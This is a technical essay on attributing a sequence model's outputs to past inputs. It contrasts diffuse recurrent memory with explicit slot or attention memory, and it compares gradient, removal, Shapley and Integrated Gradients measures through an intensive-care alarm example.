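# Tracing a sequence model's output to past inputs: diffuse memory and explicit memory

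## How sequence models keep the past, and why one wants to trace it

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a series of events in order and produces outputs along the way. The events may be words in a text, samples of a sound recording or measurements of a hospital patient. An output can depend on much earlier events, so the model has to carry information about the past forward, and whatever carries it is the model's memory. Designs differ a good deal in what that memory consists of, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to know which past events influenced a particular output.

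Suppose a model monitors a patient in intensive care. Every hour it receives a vector (a list of numbers) with the patient's average heart rate and blood pressure, a score for level of consciousness and other features, and it outputs a probability that the patient will die within the next 24 hours. At hour 40 the probability crosses a threshold and an alarm goes off, and the doctor on duty asks which of the earlier hours caused it. If the cause is a fall in blood pressure at hour 12 that the team has already treated, she may decide to wait. If it is hour 31, when a sensor had come loose, she can probably discount the alarm. All forty input vectors are on file, but she doesn't know how each one affected the probability.

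The inputs and target in this example follow a benchmark task that Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Explicit-Blurred Memory Network for Analyzing Patient Electronic Health Records*. They say that a clinical model should let users find out how important past events were for a prediction at a given time, but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what a good explanation requires.

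### Memory in a fixed-size state

The plain recurrent neural network keeps the past in a single vector $h_t$, the recurrent state, and recomputes it at every step from the previous state and the new input. In the form that Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) give in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices that stay the same from step to step once training is over. The tanh function maps each number to between −1 and 1. A last layer turns $h_t$ into the output, in this case the probability of death.

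At hour 40, this network's only record of the past is $h_{40}$. Written out, the state is $\tanh(W \tanh(W \tanh(\dots) + V x_{39}) + V x_{40})$. The measurements from hour 40 have gone through tanh once. Those from hour 12 have gone through it 29 times, and the network added another hour's measurements before each pass after the first. Suppose an hourly vector has 20 entries and the state has 64. By hour 40 the network has read 800 numbers and holds 64, and at hour 400 it will still hold 64.

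Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training works by sending an error signal backwards through the steps, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explain why that signal tends either to vanish or to blow up exponentially with the number of steps. Their remedy was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network with a separate memory cell whose content passes from one step to the next by simple addition. Multiplicative gates control what goes in and out. The input gate protects the stored content from irrelevant inputs, and the output gate protects the rest of the network from stored content that is irrelevant at the moment. In the version that later became standard, which Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) set out in *LSTM*, the cell update is

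$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$

The vector $c_t$ is the cell's content, $z_t$ is the candidate for new content, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes $f_t$, $i_t$ and $z_t$ from the current input and its previous output, $h_{t-1}$. Its current output is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is the output gate. The 1997 design had no forget gate, so a cell could only accumulate content. A later paper added the gate so that a network could reset itself.

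The gate values only partly answer the doctor's question. If one entry of the forget gate is 0.99 in every hour from 13 to 40, then 0.99 to the power of 28, or about 75%, of what the corresponding memory entry held at hour 12 remains when the alarm sounds. At 0.9 an hour, only about 5% remains. But the memory entry has also taken in new content during those 28 hours, and the survival rate doesn't measure how much of the total is old. The gate values also depend on the past, since the forget gate at hour 30 depends on the network's output at hour 29, which may itself depend on what happened at hour 12.

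A third family drops the squeezing function between one state and the next. State space models, which borrow their form from the mathematics of dynamical systems, use a linear recurrence:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In earlier models of this kind, the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every step. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the coefficients depend on the current input, so that the model can take in a relevant token (a word or piece of a word) and keep an irrelevant one from changing the state much. Once the input has fixed the coefficients, the new state is still a linear function of the old one. The state also still has a fixed size, so each further step takes the same amount of computation however long the sequence grows, which is much of the model's appeal.

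### Memory as a set of records

Attention, the central operation of the Transformer networks behind most large language models, works from a stored record of every token. From each input $x_i$ the layer computes a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$, each by multiplying $x_i$ with a matrix of weights. The output at step $t$ is a weighted average of all values so far:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

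An input whose key closely matches the current query gets a large weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The stored keys and values form the key-value cache, which grows with the sequence, from 40 pairs at hour 40 to 400 at hour 400. For each new output, the model compares the query with every stored key. Gu and Dao see a single trade-off in how much a model compresses the past. Attention does not compress it at all, which makes it effective but also means it needs a lot of memory and computation. A recurrent model needs less of both but is only as good as its compression.

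Li, Trockman and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Mixer Models*, write the linear recurrence in the same vocabulary, which makes the contrast easy to see. Their recurrent layer also computes a key and a value for each token, as row vectors, and then updates a matrix:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

So both layers start from the same ingredients. The attention layer appends the pair to a list. The recurrent layer multiplies key and value together and adds the product to a matrix that already contains all the earlier products, after which the pair no longer exists anywhere as an item of its own. (Many present-day language models are hybrids and use layers of both sorts.)

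The remaining design gives a network a memory bank outside its own state. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network, the controller, to a matrix $M_t$ whose rows serve as memory locations, or slots. To read, the controller produces a weight $w_t(i)$ for every slot $i$, and the bank returns the weighted average

$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

A write has two steps, modelled on the gates of the LSTM. The controller produces an erase vector $e_t$ and an add vector $a_t$, and each slot becomes

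$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t] + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

with weights that the controller sets separately for writing. The weights can come from content, by comparing each slot with a key that the controller emits. They can also come from location, by shifting the previous weights along to a neighbouring slot. Graves and colleagues chose weighted operations over the selection of a single slot for a practical reason: every step is then differentiable, and ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system. They call these operations "blurry", and note that a controller can focus sharply on one slot or weakly on many.

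### Diffuse and explicit memory

Memory is diffuse when several past events are blended in the same numbers, so no part of the memory belongs to a single event. The state of a plain recurrent network is the standard example. Ming and colleagues describe the relation between inputs and state as many-to-many, because a single word generally changes almost every number in the state and a single number may respond strongly to a set of words. Memory is explicit when it keeps separate records of events and the model can read each record by its address. The key-value cache, which holds one record per token, comes close to this.

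A memory bank can have slots without being explicit. For example, a bank might have two slots, each holding a single number that starts at 0, with an erase vector close enough to zero to ignore. At hour 12 the controller adds the value 4, and at hour 13 it adds 10. If it puts all of its write weight on one slot at hour 12 and all of it on the other at hour 13, the slots end up holding 4 and 10, so each slot holds the value from one hour. If it spreads the weight evenly both times, each slot receives half of 4 and half of 10 and ends up holding 7. The bank still has two slots with separate addresses, but neither slot corresponds to a single hour, and a sharp read of either one returns a mixture of both hours.

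Soft reading also mixes records, but it loses less information than soft writing. Suppose the slots hold 4 and 10 and the controller reads them with equal weights. It gets 7 again, but the bank still holds both records, and one can inspect the read weights to see how they produced the 7. Attention works this way, since it stores records separately and reads them softly. Blending records while writing them is a more serious loss because the bank no longer holds them separately.

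Diffuse and explicit memory are two ends of a scale. *Proteus* (Bayat, Behrouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar spectrum of compression, with attention at one extreme and the fixed-size recurrent state at the other. Other designs fall in between. Sliding-window attention keeps exact records of only the latest tokens. *Memory Caching* (2026) describes recurrent networks that store copies of their past states as checkpoints, so the records are separate but each one blends past inputs. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) points to a line of recurrent models that divide their memory into slots with separate keys and values, and some networks combine explicit and diffuse memory.

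A memory can, however, compress the past without blending it. A bank with eight slots that keeps eight whole hours and discards the other thirty-two has compressed the patient's history severely, yet it is fully explicit. The doctor could trace anything that came out of it, though it may not have kept the right eight hours.

The word "external" doesn't reliably indicate where a memory falls on the scale above either. *Taxonomy for Memory in RNNs*, a thesis chapter, counts the cell of an LSTM as external memory because it separates storage from computation, yet the cell would usually sit near the diffuse end of the scale.

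### The claim in three premises

Chakraborty and colleagues write that in traditional memory networks the influence of past events on outputs is "not readily quantifiable", which they attribute to operations that are "diffused and non-linear". They mainly mean networks with external memory, such as the Neural Turing Machine, rather than plain recurrent networks, and they blame the diffuse way such networks store events. They consider this one of the main reasons few people had applied memory networks to clinical data. Their remedy is to store some events exactly, one to a slot.

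They do not set the argument out step by step. Spelled out, and widened to take in recurrent states as well, it needs three premises:

1. A fixed-size state, or a bank written with soft weights, blends past events in the same numbers.
2. Blending prevents attribution: once events share the same numbers, nobody can say how much each of them influenced a given output.
3. Separate records restore attribution: if each event has a slot of its own, one can see which events an output came from.

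All three claims need qualifying. If they held without exception, the doctor's question would be impossible to answer for an LSTM and easy to answer for a network with a slot for each hour.

How much a state blends two events depends on how the network has learned to use the state's entries. An LSTM can overwrite one entry of its cell at hour 12 and then, with the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, keep that entry almost unchanged until hour 40. Although nobody designed the entry as a slot, it functions much like one for those 28 hours.

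The second premise seems the most doubtful as it stands. Even though the model blends its inputs in storage, anyone who has the model and the forty input vectors can change hour 12, run the model again and see what happens to the alarm. The complaint also names two obstacles, diffusion and nonlinearity, but a model can have the first without the second. A linear recurrence adds all its events into one state, as an LSTM does, but has no squeezing function between one state and the next. The premise may therefore depend largely on what "readily" means.

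If the controller is itself a recurrent network, what it writes to a slot at hour 12 can also depend on hours 1 to 11, so the slot may not be a separate record of hour 12. The controller's own state also lets past inputs affect the output without passing through any slot, and inspecting the slots would miss that influence.

All of this depends on the word "caused", which the doctor didn't define. Saying that hour 12 caused the alarm could mean that the alarm would not have gone off without hour 12, or that hour 12 contributed a large share of the score. For the same model and patient, one of these can be true while the other is false.

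## What it means for a past input to influence an output

Each meaning of "caused" has its own measure. To define these measures, we treat the whole network as one function $f$ that takes the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns a single number, such as the probability of death at hour 40. All state updates happen inside $f$, so the definitions are the same for a recurrent network, a Transformer or a network with a memory bank.

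A very small case is enough to show how far the measures can differ. Event A stores the value 4. Event B then sets a gate to 0.5, and the output is the product of the two:

$$f(a, g) = a \cdot g = 4 \times 0.5 = 2$$

An LSTM does roughly this when its output gate scales the content of a cell.

### Four measures of influence

Sensitivity is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. It is 0.5 for A, because a small increase in the stored value raises the output by half as much, and 4 for B. These are rates of change and depend on the units of each input, so the larger number doesn't mean that B mattered more. Recording the gate in per cent would lower B's sensitivity from 4 to 0.04 without changing the model.

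The counterfactual effect is the difference that removal makes. One replaces $x_i$ with some stand-in value $b_i$, the baseline, and runs the model again:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } b_i \text{ in place of } x_i)$$

With zero as the baseline, removing either event lowers the output from 2 to 0. Each event therefore has an effect of 2, and the effects add up to 4, twice the output. Many attribution methods start from removal. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) brings 26 of them into one framework, in which they differ in how they remove an input, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the results.

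A contribution is a share in a sum. The shares $\phi_i$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

a property known as completeness. If $f$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's own term is the natural choice. A product has no such terms. One could treat the gate as a fixed coefficient and credit A with the whole 2, or split the 2 evenly, and either way the shares add up.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a rule for choosing the shares. Let $f(x_S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ keep their real values and all others take the baseline. Then

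$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. The formula amounts to letting the inputs arrive one by one in random order and averaging the change that each brings. If A arrives first, it changes nothing, because the gate is still at 0, and B then brings the whole 2. If B arrives first, A brings the 2. The averages are 1 and 1.

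Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists as efficiency (another name for completeness), linearity, null player and symmetry. The even split depends on symmetry. Without that axiom, any weighting of the arrival orders is valid, as *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* points out. For a sequence, one might well want the events to arrive in the order they happened, which would give A 0 and B 2, so the even split of 1 and 1 partly reflects a decision to ignore time.

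| Measure | Event A | Event B | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 4 | not meaningful | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
| Counterfactual effect (baseline 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | How much lower would the output be without this event? |
| Contribution, gate taken as fixed | 2 | 0 | 2 | How much of the stored content reached the output? |
| Shapley value (baseline 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | What does this event add, averaged over all arrival orders? |

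None of these numbers is a miscalculation. They differ because A and B affect the output only in combination, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, make this exact. They write any output as

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S)$$

where $\psi(i)$ is the effect that input $i$ has independently of the others and $J(S)$ is the extra effect of the group $S$ acting together. For two inputs, $J$ is $f(x) - f(x_A) - f(x_B) + f(b)$. In the example both independent effects are 0 and $J$ is 2. Removing either member of a group destroys the whole interaction, so a removal test charges all of $J(S)$ to each member, while the Shapley value charges each member $J(S)/|S|$. That accounts for the 2 and 2 and the 1 and 1.

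Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution. An input gets all of its own independent effect, an interaction effect goes only to the inputs that take part in it, and those inputs' shares must add up to the whole interaction effect. The Shapley value satisfies all three, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. The two methods can disagree, and the principles don't determine which is right. If the output were $a g^2$, which is 1 for the same events, the Shapley value would give each event a half, whereas Integrated Gradients would give A a third and B two thirds because the gate is squared.

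The doctor also has to say whether she means the score or the alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds when the score reaches 4, and hours 12 and 31 each add 5. Each hour contributes half of the score, but the alarm would still have sounded if only one of them had been removed. If hour 12 instead adds 3.9 and hour 31 adds 0.2, hour 31 contributes only about 5% of the score, but the alarm would not have sounded without it.

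### Stored and used

All four measures concern the output. To test the separate question of whether the state still holds a record of an event, researchers usually train a small model, called a probe, to recover the event from the state. Suppose one entry of the state holds the patient's age, every weight leading out of that entry is zero, and age reaches the output by no other route. A probe could recover the age without error, but all four measures would be zero for age.

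An event can also affect the output when its contribution can't be recovered from the state. If the network keeps only the product 2, the stored value could have been 4 with a gate of 0.5, or 8 with a gate of 0.25. Event A still has the same effect on the output as before.

Trained networks hold information that they make little use of. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a recurrent model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes recovered many task variables from the model's states, but deleting the directions the probes relied on changed its behaviour about as little as deleting random directions, and much less than intervening on the whole state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked a network's internal features by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the output was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped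 the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe used.

A probe can also detect information that the network uses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the board position from its internal states. When researchers edited those states to represent a different position, the predicted moves shifted to fit the rules for that position. The editing, rather than the probes' success, showed that the network used the information.

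Even an intervention measures influence only on the output being examined. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model that mentions several candidate answers while it reasons in writing. Just before the model mentioned a candidate, the researchers replaced an internal state with one from a different point in the same text. With a probability of 0.70, the model next mentioned the candidate that matched the new state. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The result is tentative because the test was exploratory and was run after the planned experiment failed its validity check.

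### Two events that report the same fact

Removing one event at a time can miss a cause. Suppose events A and B both record the same fall in blood pressure, each as the value 4, and the output is the larger of the two, so $f = \max(4, 4) = 4$. Removing either event alone leaves the output at 4, so both counterfactual effects are 0, although removing both events lowers the output to 0. The gradient doesn't help either, because it is undefined at a tie. If A's reading were 4.01, the output's sensitivity would be 1 to A and 0 to B, and a tiny shift in the readings could reverse the two.

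In Deng and colleagues' terms, each event has an independent effect of 4, and the interaction effect is −4 because the second report adds nothing to the first. A removal test adds the full interaction effect to each event's independent effect, giving each event a score of 0. The Shapley value adds half the interaction effect to each, giving each a score of 2.

The doctor could remove hours in groups, but forty hours make 780 pairs and about a trillion subsets, so she would need some idea of which hours to group together.

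The Shapley value avoids the zeros, but it divides credit among redundant inputs. In *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026), 18 models attempt 880 programming problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one model solves it, and all the models that solve it share the credit equally. By the same rule, if ten hourly readings all show a fall in blood pressure that adds 4 to the output, each gets 0.4. A single reading of something else that adds 1 would rank above each of them, even though the fall matters four times as much. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values in general violate a consistency condition for redundant features, using the case where one input is a noisy copy of another.

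Redundancy causes another problem if one retrains the model, because two models can fit the data equally well while one relies on A and the other on B. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are collinear, meaning that they largely move together, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. It reports that the top-ranked feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets, and it proposes averaging over many models. Averaging makes sense for someone who wants to learn about the data, but the doctor wants to know about the one model that raised the alarm, and an average could credit readings that this model ignored.

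Assigning credit to a group as a whole seems more promising than dividing it among the group's members. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for attribution to groups. The doctor would also probably find "the fall in pressure between hours 12 and 21" more useful than ten small numbers.

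### What replaces a removed event

So far zero has stood in for a removed event, but that choice is doubtful in the gate-and-value example because the gate might well have stayed open at 1 if event B had never happened. With 1 as B's baseline, removing B raises the output from 2 to 4, so B's counterfactual effect is −2. The Shapley values also change, from 1 for each event to 3 for A and −1 for B. The model and the events are the same, but B now counts as having lowered the output.

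Clinical data raise the same difficulty. Setting a blood pressure reading to zero describes a dead patient rather than a missing measurement. The analyst could instead use the average over all patients, use the patient's value from the previous hour, or remove the hour so that the network takes 39 steps instead of 40. Each choice results in a different comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an attribution.

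Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out three standard ways to define the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present:

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent inputs. The reference version $v_{\text{ref}}$ replaces them with fixed values. The interventional version $v_{\text{int}}$ draws them from other cases, regardless of the present inputs, and averages the outputs. This can produce impossible patients, such as one with a healthy person's blood pressure and a coma patient's consciousness score. The conditional version $v_{\text{cond}}$ averages only over cases that agree with the present inputs, which keeps the combinations realistic.

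The conditional version keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to an input the model never uses. Suppose two thermometers always agree and the model reads only one of them. Under the conditional version, knowing either reading determines the output, so the Shapley value splits the credit evenly between the two thermometers, including the unread one. The interventional version gives the unread thermometer no credit. It is therefore better suited to explaining what this model did with this patient, even though it involves some unrealistic patients.

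A related dispute concerns inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a blood pressure reading includes some sensor error, a second channel measures only that error, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The error is unrelated to whether the patient will die. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for giving credit to such inputs. The criticism is fair if the goal is to find risk factors. But the model does use the error channel, and the doctor would want to know that a fault in it could set off the alarm. Measures of influence on the output don't show what would happen to the patient if she treated the blood pressure. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support such causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

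Some researchers try to make the baseline less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) describes proposals to average over many baselines, which makes the result more stable but still requires choosing a distribution to draw them from. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) looks for medically meaningful baselines and considers a counterfactual, an altered version of the same case that leads the model to a different result. It proves that a baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual has a tighter bound on its attribution error. The proof measures that error against the attribution the perfect counterfactual would give, so it assumes that this is the comparison one wants. I expect a doctor would often want it, since "why this result and not a normal one?" is a natural question about an alarm.

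### Events that matter through their order

An event's influence can also depend on when it happens. Suppose event A stores 4 in memory and event B halves whatever the memory holds at that moment. If A comes first, B halves the 4 and the output is 2. If B comes first, it halves an empty memory, A then stores 4, and the output is 4.

Standard attribution methods assign no credit to order. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, show the consequence with LSTMs that read eight symbols and answer yes or no. One kind of LSTM learned to answer yes if the sequence begins with a repeated symbol, another if any two neighbouring symbols are equal, and another if any symbol occurs twice. On sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, the right answer is yes under all three rules. The ordinary Shapley values are the same for all three,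 with equal credit for the first two symbols and none for the rest, so an observer could not use them to tell which rule an LSTM had learned.

Lu and Datta address this by treating each symbol's position as a separate player, so a sequence of eight symbols has sixteen players. When a position is absent, they shuffle the symbol among the free places. With this change, the first two positions received credit in the LSTMs whose rule depends on order, and no position received credit in the LSTM that detects a repeat anywhere. The shuffled sequences may not resemble anything in the training data, which Lu and Datta accept because they want to explain the model, not the data. Doubling the number of players also makes the computation much longer, since the number of subsets grows from 256 to 65,536.

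### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the predictions users often want to make about a model from an attribution can be no better than guesses. For example, a large positive share for hour 12 does not guarantee that a slightly higher value at hour 12 would have raised the probability further.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear, roughly, if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its attributions for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values applied to a model's inputs, both qualify. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

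A model with one input shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose the model outputs 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 2 at the input $x = 4$. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 2. The model might be $f(x) = x/2$, which is rising at $x = 4$. Or its output could rise to 3 at $x = 3$ and then fall by 1 per unit, reaching 2 at $x = 4$. The attribution is 2 in both cases, even though slightly increasing the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

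The general result concerns a user who looks at the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output would rise" and "it would not". In the worst case over the class of models, her rate of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true and her rate of rejecting it when it is false add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

The theorem has limits. In the example with one input, the misleading model's slope has to change between the baseline and the input, which can't happen in a linear model. For a small enough change in the input, the gradient shows which way the output moves, since it is 0.5 for one model and −1 for the other. Anyone who can run the model can also try $x = 4.1$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than more complex attribution methods.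 The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads on the particular model in the intensive care unit, but the doctor can't tell from the SHAP values alone whether it does.

Later work has mostly made the conditions more precise. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions that fit the prediction to a less complex set. By this standard, even the gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't determine how far that slope continues. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP values become informative if the model is known to be a shallow decision tree. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds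 throughout a region around the input. The paper seems the most useful of the replies because it identifies the extra information an attribution needs.

Other replies are less direct. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) redefines the scores to avoid all the known cases where they gave unsatisfactory results, but this is weaker than showing that the theorem doesn't apply. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the demand that a method be fully defined before anyone relies on it. That is a reasonable defence of rough tools, but it doesn't address the theorem.

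### Interactions and memory

The gate-and-value example doesn't depend on how the model stores its past. Suppose A and B each have a slot in an explicit memory, and the controller reads both slots exactly and multiplies their contents. Every number in the table above stays the same. The slots show which two events went into the output, but not how to divide the 2 between them. Two slots that hold the same fact are as redundant as two entries in a blended state, and each one's removal effect is still zero.

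A model can blend events and still leave its output easy to divide among them. Suppose a state adds 4 from hour 12 and 10 from hour 13, and the output is the total, 14. Nobody can recover the two values from the total alone. But if the inputs are on file and the baseline is zero, the removal effects are 4 and 10, and so are the Shapley values. The measures disagree when events interact, not merely because events share the same numbers, so blending alone does not prevent attribution.

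## How a fixed-size state blends past events

Researchers call a network's memory "distributed" when one event is stored across many units (the individual numbers that make up the state) or when many events share the same units. Events blend only in the second case. Suppose a state has six units. If the reading from hour 12 sets the first three and the reading from hour 13 sets the last three, each reading is spread across several units, but the first three still hold only the hour 12 reading. If both readings add something to all six units, every unit holds a sum of contributions from both hours.

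### A state as a sum of past inputs

A linear recurrence with fixed coefficients is the simplest case of blending. The update is $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, and the state starts at zero. After one step the state is $Bx_1$. After two it is $ABx_1 + Bx_2$, and after three it is $A^2Bx_1 + ABx_2 + Bx_3$. Every step multiplies what is already there by $A$ and adds one new term, so

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A^{t-j} B x_j$$

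If the state is a single number, with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, the inputs 2 and then 1 leave it at $0.9 \times 2 + 1 = 2.8$. The inputs 1 and then 1.9 give the same result, since $0.9 \times 1 + 1.9 = 2.8$. Infinitely many other pairs, such as 0 and then 2.8, also do. Nobody can tell from the state alone which pair produced it, and the model will behave the same way from then on whichever pair it was.

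Recording the inputs removes the ambiguity. In the first sequence, the first input contributes 1.8 to the state and the second contributes 1. In the other sequence, they contribute 0.9 and 1.9. These numbers are exact, and they match the removal effects and Shapley values, as they did for the plain total of 4 and 10. An output $y_t = C h_t$ is likewise a sum of terms $C A^{t-j} B x_j$, one for each input.

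Blending therefore doesn't prevent attribution in a linear recurrence, provided that the inputs are saved, as the doctor's forty vectors are. Attribution would be much harder if the hospital deleted the measurements and kept only the state. In a sense, the saved file is an explicit memory with one record per hour, except that the hospital keeps it and the model never reads it.

The exact shares apply to the score, but the doctor sees a probability. If the model converts scores with the usual logistic function, a score of 2.8 becomes a probability of 0.94 and a score of zero becomes 0.5, a difference of 0.44. Removing the first input of the first sequence lowers the probability by 0.21, and removing the second lowers it by 0.08. These drops add up to much less than 0.44. The final nonlinearity makes the measures disagree again, although the memory is unchanged.

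### Keys, values and interference

The recurrent layers that add products of keys and values to a matrix also build up a sum of this kind. If nothing decays, the state and the answer to a query $q$ are

$$S = \sum_i k_i^\top v_i, \qquad qS = \sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The query retrieves every stored value at once, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

Suppose the values are single numbers, so that the state is just a vector. The first pair has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, and adds (10, 0) to the state. The second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5, and adds (3, 4). The state is now (13, 4). Looking up the first key returns 13, which is the stored value of 10 plus interference of 3, the second value multiplied by the overlap of 0.6 between the keys. Looking up the second key returns $0.6 \times 13 + 0.8 \times 4 = 11$, although the stored value is 5. Keys at right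 angles to each other would not interfere, but when keys have $d$ entries, at most $d$ of them can all be at right angles.

Interference makes the answer wrong, but we can still trace it easily. Because both pairs are on record, we can identify exactly which event added the extra 3 and made the state return 13 instead of 10.

The amount of interference also depends on how one reads the state. The query (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the second key and has a match of 1 with the first, so it returns $13 - 3 = 10$, the correct value. With two numbers in the state and two known keys, both values are still recoverable. A third pair would put three unknown values into two numbers, and then no query could recover all three. (Some layers reduce interference at the time of writing instead, by first subtracting what the state already returns for the key.)

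### How much a state can hold

Herbert Jaeger proved a general limit for recurrent networks. The test feeds the network a stream of independent random numbers $s(t)$ and, for each delay $k$, fits a linear readout $y_k$ that tries to reproduce the input from $k$ steps ago. The squared correlation between the two serves as the score:

$$MC_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}^2\big(s(t-k),\, y_k(t)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_k)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} MC_k \le N$$

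where $N$ is the number of units. A score of 1 means perfect recall. By this limit a network with 64 units could recall the last 64 inputs perfectly, or the last 128 with a score of a half each, but it couldn't recall 128 perfectly. The proof assumes independent inputs. Hourly blood pressures are far from independent, since each is partly predictable from its neighbours, so a state may well carry more of a patient's history than the limit suggests.

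Noise lowers the capacity further. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, measure how strong the trace of each past input is relative to the noise in the state. A chain of units shows why the design of the network matters so much. The input enters at the first unit, and at every step each unit passes its content to the next, multiplied by a gain $g$. If every unit also adds noise of the same strength as the signal, the signal-to-noise ratio of the input from $k$ steps ago is

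$$J(k) = \frac{g^{2k}}{1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{2k}}$$

According to Ganguli's lecture slides, the total over all delays depends on the gain. With a gain below 1, the total stays bounded however long the chain is. At 1 it grows with the logarithm of $N$, and above 1 it grows in proportion to $N$. For 64 units, the formula gives totals of about 1.3 at a gain of 0.5, 4.7 at a gain of 1 and 48 at a gain of 2. Amplification increases the total because it lifts the signal above the noise that later units add.

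But a gain of 2 would make the signal at the last unit about nine billion billion times as large as at the first. Real units saturate, as the tanh function does, and Ganguli and colleagues find that the capacity of saturating networks cannot exceed the square root of $N$.

Neither limit says how often a network would recall a stored item correctly. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, work this out for networks with random weights. Each input is one of $D$ symbols, and the matrix $\Phi$ turns it into a random pattern over all $N$ units. A matrix $W$, which rotates the state without shrinking it, then acts at every step. After $M$ symbols the state is

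$$x_M = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W^{M-m}\, \Phi\, a_m$$

where $a_m$ marks the symbol at step $m$. This is the unrolled sum again, and one can also read it as a store of keys and values, since the number of rotations that a pattern has gone through serves as its time stamp. To read the symbol from $K$ steps ago, one undoes $K$ rotations, compares the result with all $D$ patterns and picks the best match. The correct pattern gets a score of about 1. The others get about 0, plus noise from all the other stored symbols, which Frady and colleagues call crosstalk. For long sequences the gap between right and wrong, in units of that noise, is

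$$s = \sqrt{N/M}$$

The formula is the same for every distribution of random patterns they consider. They also derive the gap needed for an error rate $\epsilon$:

$$s^2 \approx 4\,[\ln(D-1) - \ln(2\epsilon)]$$

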